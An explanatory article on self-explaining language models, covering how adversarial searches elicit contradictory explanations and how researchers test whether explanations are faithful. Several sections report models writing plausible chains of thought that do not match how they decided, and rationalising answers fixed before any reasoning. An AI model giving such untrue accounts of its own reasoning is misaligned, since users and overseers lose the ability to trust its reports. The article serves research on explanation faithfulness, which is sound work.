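# Inconsistent explanations across inputs, and whether a language model believes the reasons it gives

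## What is a self-explaining model, and when do its explanations conflict?

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that gives an answer together with a reason for it in ordinary language, called an explanation. For instance, a system that steers a car might change lanes and add that a school bus ahead is stopping. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, contrasts such models with post-hoc methods, which are separate tools for explaining a model that has already been trained, for example by fitting a simple equation to its behaviour around one input. Post-hoc methods don't affect the model's answers, but a self-explaining model generates explanations itself, and training it to do so can change what it answers. Early self-explaining models had two connected modules, one to predict and one to explain; a large language model does both by writing text.

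A model can give contradictory reasons for its answers to two related inputs. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) found a model that supported one answer with "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and another with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". To understand how a model comes to write such sentences, it helps to know the task and the dataset from which many early models learned to explain.

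The task is natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise contradicts it, and neutral if neither is true. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the premise "Two doctors perform surgery on patient" and the hypothesis "Two doctors are performing surgery on a man". The right label is neutral because, as a human annotator explained, "Not every patient is a man."

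That reason comes from e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs with human-written explanations. The pairs come from the older Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in which the premises are existing image captions and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020, *NILE*). To add the explanations, Camburu had crowd workers highlight the words that could account for the label and then write a sentence using those words.

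Image captions require common sense more than close reading, so the annotators mostly wrote general knowledge, such as "A dog is an animal". Without being asked to, they also used stock phrasings, such as "X is a type of Y" for entailment and "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral. A model trained on e-SNLI therefore learned to produce short general statements, and it is easy to construct pairs of these that contradict each other.

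### Explanation first or answer first

A model can write its reason before the answer or after it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, puts the two orders as conditional probabilities. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation. An answer-first model draws $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$ and then $z$ from $p(z \mid x, y)$, so the explanation cannot have affected an answer that was already there. An explanation-first model draws $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$ and then $y$ from $p(y \mid x, z)$, so the explanation is one of the things on which the answer can depend. (Sun lists a third arrangement, in which one model learns to produce both together, but a model that writes from left to right still has to put one of them first.)

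Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions in an extreme form of explanation-first model. It generated an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone. That second network reached a test accuracy of 96.83%, which suggests that the wording of an e-SNLI explanation usually reveals its label.

In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, so the explanation also comes first, although researchers introduced the practice mainly to get better answers. Reasoning models do this by default. The five open models that Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* write their thinking between an opening and a closing marker, then give the answer.

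Today's reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. The reply that the user reads often contains a further explanation, written after the thinking, when the answer may already be settled. A chat model that replies without a thinking stage can explain before or after it answers, depending on the prompt. If the user asks "why?" after seeing the answer, the explanation comes after the answer for any model.

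A model may make a decision before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new decision in its chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer fixed in this way a pre-committed answer, and reports that a simple probe can identify it before the chain of thought begins.

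There is also evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer that follows. Pal and colleagues gave several models the same reasoning text, after another model had removed any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers, which shows that the reasoning can lead a different model to the same mistake. Writing the reason first therefore allows it to shape the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

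### Two claims in one explanation

"A dirt bike is a motorbike" is a claim about the world that anyone can check without looking at the model. When a model gives this sentence as the reason for its answer, the sentence also implies that this fact led the model to its label, even though the words don't mention the model.

Jang and colleagues found a pair of contradictory explanations from WT5, a language model trained to explain its answers. The premise was "A man is riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert." For the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", WT5 gave the label entailment and the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. For "The man is riding a motorbike", it gave the label contradiction and the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

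Nobody knows what happened inside the network in either case, so what follows is guesswork. In the first case, the network may have relied on a shortcut, because short hypotheses that repeat a word from the premise, as this one does, were usually labeled entailment in training. The claim about the world would then be true, but the claim about the decision would be false. In the second case, the network may really have treated dirt bikes as a separate kind of vehicle and rejected the hypothesis for that reason. Its explanation would then be wrong about the world but right about the decision.

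The shortcut is plausible. Camburu describes a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist documents with 94% accuracy on test data, partly by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". If someone had trained that classifier on human examples to explain its predictions, it might well have given sensible theological reasons.

Whether the model believes its explanation is therefore a different question for each claim. For the claim about the world, the model's answers to other questions about dirt bikes are evidence of whether it treats them as motorbikes in general. The claim about the decision is about the model itself. A model might show every sign of believing that dirt bikes are motorbikes and still have no information about why it chose "entailment".

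A model's claim about how it handles a kind of request can sometimes be checked directly. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a user asks a model how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and the model answers that it will not respond to them. Sending the model such requests then shows whether this is true. An explanation of a single answer is harder to test, because it is unclear from "a dirt bike is a motorbike" which other answers the model should give if that was truly its reason.

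### Plausibility, faithfulness and consistency

Researchers grade explanations on three properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two of them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and Pal and colleagues count factual correctness and logical coherence as part of it. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Readers judging plausibility are mostly judging what the explanation claims about the world, not what it claims about the model's decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against mixing up the two properties, because a sound argument for the right answer may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be convincing even when the answer is wrong.

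A model is consistent if its explanations and answers on different inputs do not contradict each other, so judging consistency takes at least two inputs. Camburu and colleagues call two explanations inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the inputs and answers they are meant to explain. In their example, a model answers questions about a picture. Asked "Is there an animal in the image?", it answers yes, "Because there is a dog in the image." Asked "Can you see a Husky in the image?" about the same picture, it answers no, "Because there is no dog in the image." The answers are compatible, since the animal could be a dachshund or a cat, but the explanations contradict each other. A test that compared only the answers would miss this inconsistency.

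(The word has a second use that is worth keeping apart. When Pal and colleagues measure consistency, they mean agreement between different models that have received the same reasoning.)

An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two. Suppose the picture does contain a dog. Camburu and colleagues point out that the model may have detected the dog when processing the first question but missed it when processing the second. "There is no dog in the image" would then faithfully explain the second answer, even though anyone looking at the picture would reject it and it contradicts the model's earlier explanation.

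If the shortcut explanation is right, the dirt bike example shows plausibility alone. Readers would accept "A dirt bike is a motorbike", but the label would have come from something else, and the model stated the opposite when given the next hypothesis. Showing consistency alone requires an invented model. Its developers could have trained it to write "a dirt bike is a boat" whenever a dirt bike came up, and to memorise a label for each pair that happens to fit that statement. Its outputs would never contradict each other, but no reader would accept the explanation, and the sentence would play no part in producing the label.

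Explanations that are plausible but not faithful cause the most concern, partly because the usual training encourages them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns to explain from human-written explanations, as models trained on e-SNLI do. It learns what people find convincing, but nothing in the training ties its explanations to its decisions. According to the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), which cites tests of 15 models, larger and later models have the same problem. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading systems at the time, could write chains of thought that sounded logical but did not match the actual decision process.

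Plausible explanations are not necessarily consistent either. On a set of common-sense questions, human raters gave WT5's explanations a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of an older model called CAGE 0.43. Yet Jang and colleagues found contradictions for 0.95% of the test questions with WT5 and 0.42% with CAGE. Both rates are low and this is a single comparison, so it is too little evidence to conclude that better-sounding explanations are less consistent, but it does show that consistency cannot be inferred from quality.

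### Conflicts within a context and conflicts without one

"There is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" contradict each other only if they describe the same image, though they may answer different questions. Camburu and colleagues therefore divide an input into a context part, which stays fixed, and a variable part, which changes. In this example, the image is the context part and the question is the variable part. In natural language inference, the premise is the context part and the hypothesis is the variable part.

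Other pairs of explanations conflict regardless of the input. "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" cannot both be true, even if one came from a caption about a market and the other from a caption about a football match. Camburu and colleagues' automated search on their e-SNLI model found such pairs, including "Snowboarding is done outside" and "Snowboarding is not done outside". The dirt bike explanations shared a premise, but they would also contradict each other if their premises were different.

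Some pairs of explanations are hard to classify. With a premise about a man talking to guards, the same e-SNLI model produced "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" for one hypothesis and "A man is a prisoner" for another. These conflict in that context if both are about the man in the caption, but the second is merely absurd if it is a generalisation about men.

The difference affects what we can conclude about the model's beliefs. A conflict about a particular picture could be a perceptual error, where the model processed the picture twice and got two results, as a person might miss a dog in a photograph and spot it on a second look. We could then say that the model's view of the picture changed, without concluding anything about its general knowledge. Stand-alone conflicts can't be explained this way, because whether a woman is a person doesn't depend on the caption. They therefore make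 it harder to credit the model with a settled view.

Explanations can also conflict because of unstated assumptions. Camburu and colleagues imagine a recommender system that advises a user against one film because it is a horror film, and recommends another to the same user for the same reason. Both films may be horror films, but the first explanation makes sense only if the user dislikes horror, and the second only if the user likes it. Conversely, sentences that look contradictory may both be true. Many dirt bikes are motorbikes if the word means any two-wheeler with an engine, but not if it means one that is legal on the road.

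If someone says that a dirt bike is a motorbike and, within a minute, that it is not, there are several possible explanations. She may have changed her mind, or used the word in two senses. She may hold both opinions without ever having compared them. Or she may have no opinion on dirt bikes, and each time have said whatever made the answer she had just given look reasonable. Her other remarks and her behavior would help to decide between these. So would a view of what it takes to believe something, but philosophers disagree about that. What can she be said to believe, and does it make sense to ask the same of a model?

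## How are contradictory explanations found?

Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions by reading a model's explanations one after another, and found none. They had more success when they took an explanation the model had already given, wrote sentences that contradicted it, and then looked for a question that would get the model to write one of those sentences.

Researchers call this an adversarial attack, meaning a search for inputs that make a model fail. Most attacks on language models change an input slightly so that the answer flips. Here the new input could be quite different from the old one, as long as it was realistic for the task, and the new answer could be right or wrong. However, the model had to produce a particular sentence word for word, which is an unusually strict target. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on text summarisers that forced one chosen word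 into the summary 99% of the time, but three chosen words only 37% of the time.

### Working backwards from an explanation

The model under attack was the explanation-first e-SNLI model, which goes from a premise and a hypothesis to an explanation. The researchers trained another model to go the opposite way, from the premise and an explanation back to a hypothesis. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{RevExpl}(x_c, e_m(x)) = x_v$$

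where $x_c$ is the context part of the input (the premise), $x_v$ is the variable part (the hypothesis) and $e_m(x)$ is the explanation that model $m$ gives for the whole input. On test data, this reverse model reproduced the original hypothesis exactly 32.78% of the time. It didn't have to do better than that, since many hypotheses can go with the same explanation and the attack needs only one that works.

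Their running example has the premise "A dog is in the park" and the hypothesis "An animal is in the park". Suppose the model answers entailment and explains, "Dog is a type of animal." A program then uses two rules to write sentences that contradict this explanation.

The simpler rule deletes "not" or "n't". If an explanation contains several of these, the program deletes them one at a time, making a new sentence each time. It never adds a "not", because that might produce bad grammar. The dog explanation contains neither "not" nor "n't", so this rule produces no new sentence from it.

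The other rule uses the e-SNLI annotators' stock phrasings. The researchers listed 13 for entailment, 6 for neutral and 9 for contradiction, not counting small variants such as "is" and "are". Only one label can be right for a given premise and hypothesis, so they reasoned that an explanation rewritten in a different label's phrasing should contradict the original. For example, "Dog is a type of animal" fits the entailment phrasing "X is a type of Y". Putting "dog" and "animal" into the neutral and contradiction phrasings gives 15 sentences, which Camburu sorts by label in her thesis. The neutral sentences include "not every dog is animal" and "dog is not necessarily animal", and the contradiction sentences include "dog is not animal", "dog is the opposite of animal" and "dog and animal are different".

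Many of these explanations are ungrammatical, but the reverse model was trained on human-written hypotheses and usually produced a sensible hypothesis even from a clumsy explanation. The researchers dropped the 2.6% of test inputs whose explanations had no negation and matched none of the phrasings.

The published example ends with the list, but the remaining steps can be filled in. The reverse model receives "A dog is in the park" together with "dog is not animal" and writes a hypothesis, perhaps "The animal is in the park". The original model then reads the same premise with this new hypothesis and writes an explanation. If it repeats that a dog is a type of animal, the attempt has failed. If it writes "dog is not animal", the program finds an exact match on its list and records a pair of contradictory explanations. If it writes "A dog is not an animal", the program misses the contradiction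 because the extra articles prevent an exact match. The program repeats this process for every sentence on the list and every input in the test set.

### How often the first search succeeded

From 9,824 test inputs, the search turned up 1,044 conflicts. Several new hypotheses often led to the same pair of explanations (1.93 on average), so only 540 pairs were distinct. The researchers then checked by hand whether the new hypotheses were realistic, since a contradiction provoked by gibberish wouldn't mean much. In a random sample of 100, 82 were. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82% to the whole set gives the headline result:

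$$540 \times 0.82 \approx 443, \qquad \frac{443}{9{,}824} \approx 4.51\%$$

The estimate comes from a sample of 100, so the true share of realistic hypotheses could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 88%, which would put the result between 4.0% and 4.9%. The result is also only roughly the share of inputs for which the search found a contradiction, because it divides the number of pairs of explanations by the number of test inputs.

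Attempts at manual scanning show that an ordinary user would catch fewer contradictory explanations than the automated search finds. The researchers first read the explanations for 50 test inputs and found no conflict, though the inputs covered such varied topics that a conflict was unlikely. They then chose three topics on which the automated search had succeeded, and read a random 20 of the 1,150 examples that contained the word "woman", all 16 about snowboarding and the only one about a prisoner. Again they found no conflict.

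Finally, they tried hypotheses that other researchers had designed to make such models predict wrong labels. When the premise described a bird above water and the hypothesis called it a swan, the model generated the explanation "Not all birds are a swan." With the two words swapped, it generated "A swan is a bird."

These scans were small. Twenty explanations make 190 of the roughly 660,000 possible pairs among the 1,150 examples about women, so the scan could have missed many conflicts. The snowboarding scan is more informative because it covered every example in the test set. For the 16 ordinary examples, the model wrote nothing like the claim that snowboarding is not done outside. It made that claim only after the reverse model supplied the hypothesis "The guy is outside".

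Conflicts were therefore probably rare in ordinary use, as Camburu and colleagues also concluded. But "The guy is outside" is a normal thing to say about a picture, so someone who tried enough hypotheses on the same caption could still run into a contradiction by accident.

### A faster search with a database of opposites

Jang and colleagues kept the reverse model and the exact match but changed how the contradictory sentences are written. They objected that the stock phrasings must be compiled by hand for every new dataset and miss contradictions that depend on opposites, such as "talented" and "untalented". They instead drew on ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge stored as triples such as {dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle}.

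There are three rules. The negation rule can now add a "not" as well as remove one, but it adds one only to simple sentences such as "A is B" or "A has B", so that the result stays grammatical. The antonym rule replaces one adjective or adverb with its opposite from ConceptNet. The noun rule replaces the last word of the sentence, if it is a noun, with one that ConceptNet lists as distinct from it or opposite to it. This rule is limited to the last word because the part-of-speech tagger sometimes made mistakes in the middle of a sentence. The search got NILE, another model that explains its labels on e-SNLI, to generate both "Young adults are young" and "Young adults are seniors".

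It also found the dirt bike pair. "A dirt bike is a motorbike" has the form "A is B", so the negation rule could add a "not". The reverse model then used the negated sentence and the premise to write a hypothesis in which the man is "riding" a motorbike instead of "on" one. WT5 responded to it with exactly the negated sentence on the list.

Jang and colleagues report two measures. The success rate is the share of test inputs for which the search finds at least one conflict, and the hit rate is the share of the contradictory sentences that the model actually writes:

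$$S_r = \frac{N_c}{|D_{\text{test}}|}, \qquad H_r = \frac{|I_s|}{|I_e|}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of test inputs with at least one conflict, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test set, $I_e$ is the set of contradictory sentences that the rules produce, and $I_s$ is the subset of $I_e$ that the model generates from the new inputs. An input with four conflicts counts once in the success rate and four times in the hit rate.

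They tested NILE on e-SNLI and CAGE on Cos-E, a set of common-sense questions with three answer choices each. They tested WT5-base, a version of WT5 with 220 million parameters, on both datasets. For Cos-E, the search kept the question and the right answer fixed and changed the two wrong answers. The human ratings in the table measure how well an explanation justifies the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

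| Model and dataset | Success rate | Hit rate | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.27% | 0.80 |
| WT5-base, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 1.70% | 0.76 |
| CAGE, Cos-E | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| WT5-base, Cos-E | 0.95% | 0.12% | 0.55 |

The 12.88% for WT5-base and the 4.51% from the earlier work are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different searches, and one counts pairs of explanations while the other counts inputs. For a fairer comparison, Jang and colleagues also ran the older search on WT5-base. It found conflicts for 2.19% of the e-SNLI inputs and took 10 days, while the new one took 40 minutes. On the same model and data, changing only the search raised the result almost sixfold.

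The new search is faster because it tries far fewer sentences. For WT5-base on e-SNLI, the old phrasings produced about 24 million contradictory sentences, and the model wrote 384 of them. The new rules produced about 88,000, and the model wrote 1,494. More than 98% of the attempts still failed, which is further evidence that conflicts were uncommon.

Using the same search to compare two models can also mislead. NILE had a much lower success rate than WT5-base but a higher hit rate, probably because the rules could write fewer contradictory sentences for NILE's explanations. If NILE's conflicts were spread over inputs in the same way as WT5-base's, there were only about 16,000 such sentences. NILE may therefore seem more consistent partly because the search made fewer attempts to find contradictions.

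On Cos-E, WT5-base had better-rated explanations than CAGE but more conflicts. This comparison also rests on very few cases, since the whole Cos-E search elicited only 13 contradictory sentences from WT5-base. On e-SNLI, the better-rated model, NILE, had fewer conflicts.

### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Both searches miss contradictions. If a model wrote "Dirt bikes aren't motorbikes" after "A dirt bike is a motorbike", neither program would record the contradiction unless the new sentence was on the list word for word. Each program also compares a new explanation only with the one it started from, so it would not count a contradiction between two new explanations, or between a new explanation and something the model had written about another caption. The e-SNLI experiments never varied the premise, although many of the explanations were general statements unrelated to it. Camburu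 and colleagues noted that they could have varied the premise too, but left this for later.

These searches can miss contradictions, so the true number could be much higher than the number they find. On WT5-base, the older search found apparent contradictions for only about a sixth as many inputs as the newer one. If the newer search's results were real contradictions, the older search must have missed most of the contradictions that existed.

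That assumption needs checking, because the searches can record contradictions that aren't there. For example, "dog is not the same as animal" is listed as contradicting "dog is a type of animal", but the two are compatible, since cats are animals too. "Dog is different than animal" and "dog and animal are different" have the same problem. The argument for swapping phrasings was that only one label can be right. That is true for a particular premise and hypothesis, but general statements about dogs and animals may both be true even if they are phrased in the styles of different labels.

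In one published example, the premise was "Biker riding through the forest". The model rejected a hypothesis about a man on a highway, with the explanation "Biker and man are different". It then accepted a hypothesis about a man riding his bike through the forest, with the explanation "A biker is a man". The first explanation is ambiguous. It could mean only that the two words have different meanings, in which case the explanations are compatible. It could also mean that the biker in the premise is not a man, in which case they conflict. The second reading fits the model's rejection of the hypothesis better.

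Camburu and colleagues print eight pairs, and at least one besides the biker pair is doubtful. In it, the model wrote "A hockey player in helmet is playing hockey" and later that a hockey player in a helmet "doesn't imply playing hockey". The first may simply describe the caption, while the second denies a general rule. Other pairs are clearly contradictory, such as "A family is a group of people" and "A family is not a group of people". The examples suggest that some false alarms occurred, but eight pairs chosen for print can't give an error rate.

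Camburu and colleagues count any exact match with the list as a contradiction, and they report no check of whether the explanations really contradicted each other. For the 4.51% figure, people checked only whether the new hypotheses were realistic. The figure therefore excludes unrealistic inputs, but it may include pairs of explanations that are compatible.

Jang and colleagues manually checked 3,000 detected conflicts and found that ConceptNet lists "man" and "person" as opposites, so their program could have treated "A biker is a man" and "A biker is a person" as a contradiction. They blocked a handful of such entries. They also removed pairs in which both explanations were negative, because "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike" are both true. They used the 3,000 conflicts to fix their rules, but don't report how many of the remaining pairs were real contradictions. Their other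 manual check, on 50 new hypotheses per model, asked only whether the inputs were natural.

At least one doubtful pair of supposedly contradictory explanations remained among the published examples. When asked what a stove does to the place it is in, CAGE explained one answer with "a stove heats the room" and another with "a stove heats the outside". A stove could do both, so these explanations don't necessarily contradict each other.

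### Searches on newer models

Camburu and colleagues suggested replacing the exact match with a model trained to recognise contradictions. This would now be easy, since recognising contradictions is part of natural language inference, and a large language model can judge two explanations without special training. Yet no one appears to have published a rerun of either search on a chat or reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, with either kind of judge.

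A rerun would need a judge like this, because today's models often write explanations several paragraphs long, which would almost never match a prepared sentence word for word. The judge should also receive the inputs, because without the caption and the labels it would have even less information than a human reader for deciding whether "Biker and man are different" conflicts with "A biker is a man".

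Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, applied the idea to questions about images, but with models built from DistilGPT2, a small language model. They replaced words in the questions with synonyms or erased objects from the images, then mainly measured how closely the new explanations resembled human-written ones. A drop in this score shows that the explanations got worse, but not that they contradicted the old ones. In one example, the original explanation is that a woman is wearing goggles to protect her eyes. When "using" replaces "wearing" in the question, the new explanation is that she is using a camera to take photographs. This is a poor answer to a question about goggles, but it doesn't contradict the first explanation, because a person can wear goggles and use a camera.

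The researchers also found clearer conflicts. A model was asked whether a photograph of people in costume showed an event, and the correct answer was yes. When "invitational" replaced "event" in the question, the model answered no, "because there are no people in the picture". Erasing objects is a less suitable test of consistency because it changes the image, which is the context part of the input, and explanations of different images needn't agree. The researchers left larger vision-language models for future work.

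Other recent methods use language models to write questions or judge explanations, but they don't search for contradictory explanations across inputs. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns an explanation into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer a consistent model would give. In one example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers, and a model says the guest with the flyers is the one who is giving. The program's follow-up question is whether donating items is giving, and the consistent answer is no. At least two human evaluators gave full marks to 45% of the questions from the best version, but the experiments measured the quality of the questions rather than how often the model contradicted itself.

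*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) uses a language model as judge to compare a model's explanation with its own earlier reasoning on the same question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests explanations against what a model does when the researchers change its input.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) came closest to a large search on recent models, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They needed no reverse model because they fixed the questions in advance. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?", where the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. They asked 15 models from 2024 and 2025 each question ten times, and had a language model read the replies.

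To screen out random mistakes, they counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. The share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

These pairs were identified by their conflicting answers, and a language model sorted the reasons only afterwards. Many of the reasons also contradict each other. When asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages and answered yes. When the question was reversed, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages and again answered yes. Its figure for *House of Leaves* stayed at around 700.

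Arcuschin and colleagues found changed facts of this sort in 51.2% of the pairs they counted for GPT-4o-mini and in all seven they counted for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is about 7% of all question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sorting was not very reliable, because different judges agreed only moderately on the categories.

False alarms can substantially inflate the measured rates. Earlier versions of their data gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, but after five rounds of removing ambiguous questions, the range fell to between 0.04% and 13.49%. No one has reported cleaning the e-SNLI pairs as thoroughly.

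A new search would also need to ask each question more than once, since a chat model can give a different explanation each time. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more replies from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the pairs still met their criteria.

Because the method starts from answers, it is likely to miss cases where the reasons conflict but the answers don't. One of the paper's examples comes close. When asked whether Zhao E died earlier than an Italian cardinal who died in 1133, GPT-4o correctly answered yes ten times out of ten, and each time described her as a Chinese warrior or heroine of the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220. When the names were reversed, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six of ten replies and as an empress in another. It still gave the right answer seven times, once on the grounds that the poet died in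 1131.

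## Does a contradiction show a bad decision or an untrue explanation?

When a model writes "A dirt bike is a motorbike" for one hypothesis and "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" for another, according to Camburu and colleagues, it may have made at least one of its decisions in a faulty way, or at least one of its explanations may not describe how it reached the answer. Both faults can occur together, and the two sentences don't show which is present.

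When two of a model's explanations contradict each other, at least one explanation is unfaithful or at least one decision was unsound. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on a claim to reach one answer and on the denial of that claim to reach the other. Either the claim or its denial is false, so one decision rested on a falsehood.

The questions about the dog and the Husky can illustrate either fault. Suppose the dog is a dachshund. If the model failed to detect it the second time, its explanation was faithful but its decision was faulty. If the model detected it both times and answered no because a dachshund isn't a Husky, the decision was sound but the explanation was untrue. A user would see the same answers and explanations in both cases.

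A faulty decision can still give a right answer. Here, the answer is right whether or not the model noticed the dog, because the picture contains no Husky. Comparing the answers shows that a decision was bad only when they can't both be right. WT5's two labels for the dirt bike hypotheses can't both be right, so it made at least one bad decision, but either explanation could also be untrue.

### Chance and wording

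Chat models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different replies. Suppose a share $a$ of the replies to one question say that a dirt bike is a motorbike, a share $b$ of the replies to another question say so, and all the other replies deny it. One reply to each question will then conflict with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

If both shares are 0.7, the replies conflict 42% of the time. Two replies to the *same* question would conflict just as often, so changing the question has made no difference. Camburu and colleagues' argument still holds for any two conflicting replies, since one of them must involve a bad decision or an untrue explanation. But the conflict is no longer a reason to think that the model treats the two inputs differently, because chance alone could produce it.

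Researchers therefore need a baseline for how often the model contradicts itself when the prompt stays the same. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a single run is never definitive evidence about faithfulness. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), the researchers included such a baseline by resending some prompts unchanged between three days and four weeks later.

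Repeating a prompt doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to irrelevant wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) give a larger example in *Position*, from a test of whether a small open model used stereotypes about four groups of people. When the prompts asked for a story, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of the texts for every group. When they asked for an HR memo, no group exceeded 5%. If a harmless rewording produces as many contradictions as the change under study, the contradictions reveal little about that change.

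Ambiguity is a different problem, because the two explanations may not contradict each other. In one of the question pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a large thinking budget, usually answered the first question by saying that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad, and the second by saying the reverse. In seven of ten replies to the first question, it referred to Mérida's "city proper" or "urban area", typically with a figure under 40 km². Spanish Wikipedia gives the area as 26.98 km² and English Wikipedia as 59.39 km², so replies with a small figure and a large one could both be correct about some boundary. The two answers still conflict unless the boundary changes between them, and the model didn't tell the reader that it had changed.

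### What the order of writing settles

In the model that Camburu and colleagues attacked, one network generated an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. When the first network generated "Snowboarding is not done outside" for the hypothesis "The guy is outside", the second chose the label "contradiction", so the explanation must have caused the label. An explanation can't be irrelevant to the answer in a model built like this, so two contradictory explanations do point to a bad decision.

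Even so, the second network may have reacted to the word "not" without using anything about snowboarding, because the phrasing of an e-SNLI explanation usually reveals its label.

It is also unexplained why the first network generated the sentence. It may have associated snowboarding with being indoors. Or it may in effect have chosen contradiction for an unrelated reason and then generated a sentence in the usual phrasing for that label. In that case, the sentence would convey a decision the network had already made, and the real reason would not appear anywhere.

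A chat model that explains before it answers is less constrained, because it can still read the question when it writes the answer. Researchers can test whether it uses its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the full reasoning wasn't needed to produce it. On some tasks the stated reasoning was unfaithful, and larger models were often less faithful than smaller ones, though the models tested are now several generations old.

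An explanation written after the answer can still be accurate, as a person's account of an earlier choice can be. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this happens often, because a model writes the explanation by the same process that produced the answer and has no separate information about how that process went. A model could make two sound decisions and then write contradictory explanations of them, so a contradiction is weaker evidence of a bad decision here than in the e-SNLI model.

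### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

Two tests check for unfaithful explanations directly, without relying on contradictions. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) applied them to versions of T5-base, a small language model, that they had trained to give answers and explain them. They used the datasets e-SNLI, Cos-E and ComVE. In ComVE, the model reads two sentences and picks the one that goes against common sense.

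The insertion test starts with an input and the model's answer to it. A second model proposes short insertions that might change the answer, four at each of four random positions. When an insertion changes the answer, a program checks whether the explanation of the new answer mentions any of the inserted words. Those words changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention at least one of them, and the test counts an explanation that mentions none as unfaithful.

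In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered neutral, because "Not all men are tall." When the editor changed the hypothesis to "a blue suit", the model answered contradiction and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The new label is right, since a black suit isn't blue, but the explanation leaves out the color. This looks like a reasonable decision with an untrue explanation, though nobody could tell that from the two explanations alone.

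The rebuilding test checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer. For e-SNLI, a program matches the explanation to one of the stock phrasings, extracts the two statements, and gives them to the model as a new premise and hypothesis. If the explanation was faithful, the label should stay the same.

Here the original hypothesis was that some people were having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the premise was rebuilt as "People are talking" and the hypothesis as "They are having a chat," the model answered entailment. It explained that one sentence rephrases the other, which contradicts its first explanation. Neutral was the right label for the original input, but for a different reason. The premise doesn't say that anyone is about to go to work.

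ComVE needs a different procedure. If the model rejects "He ate a brick for lunch" because bricks are not food, the program replaces the sensible sentence with "Bricks are not food" and checks that the model still rejects the sentence about eating a brick.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four ways of arranging the answer and the explanation. The table gives the range across the four, as a share of all test inputs. The insertion columns combine the editor's insertions with those from a simpler method, which added random adjectives and adverbs.

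| Dataset | An insertion changed the answer | It did, and the explanation omitted the inserted words | The rebuilt input changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| Cos-E | 57–67% | 49–59% | not tested |
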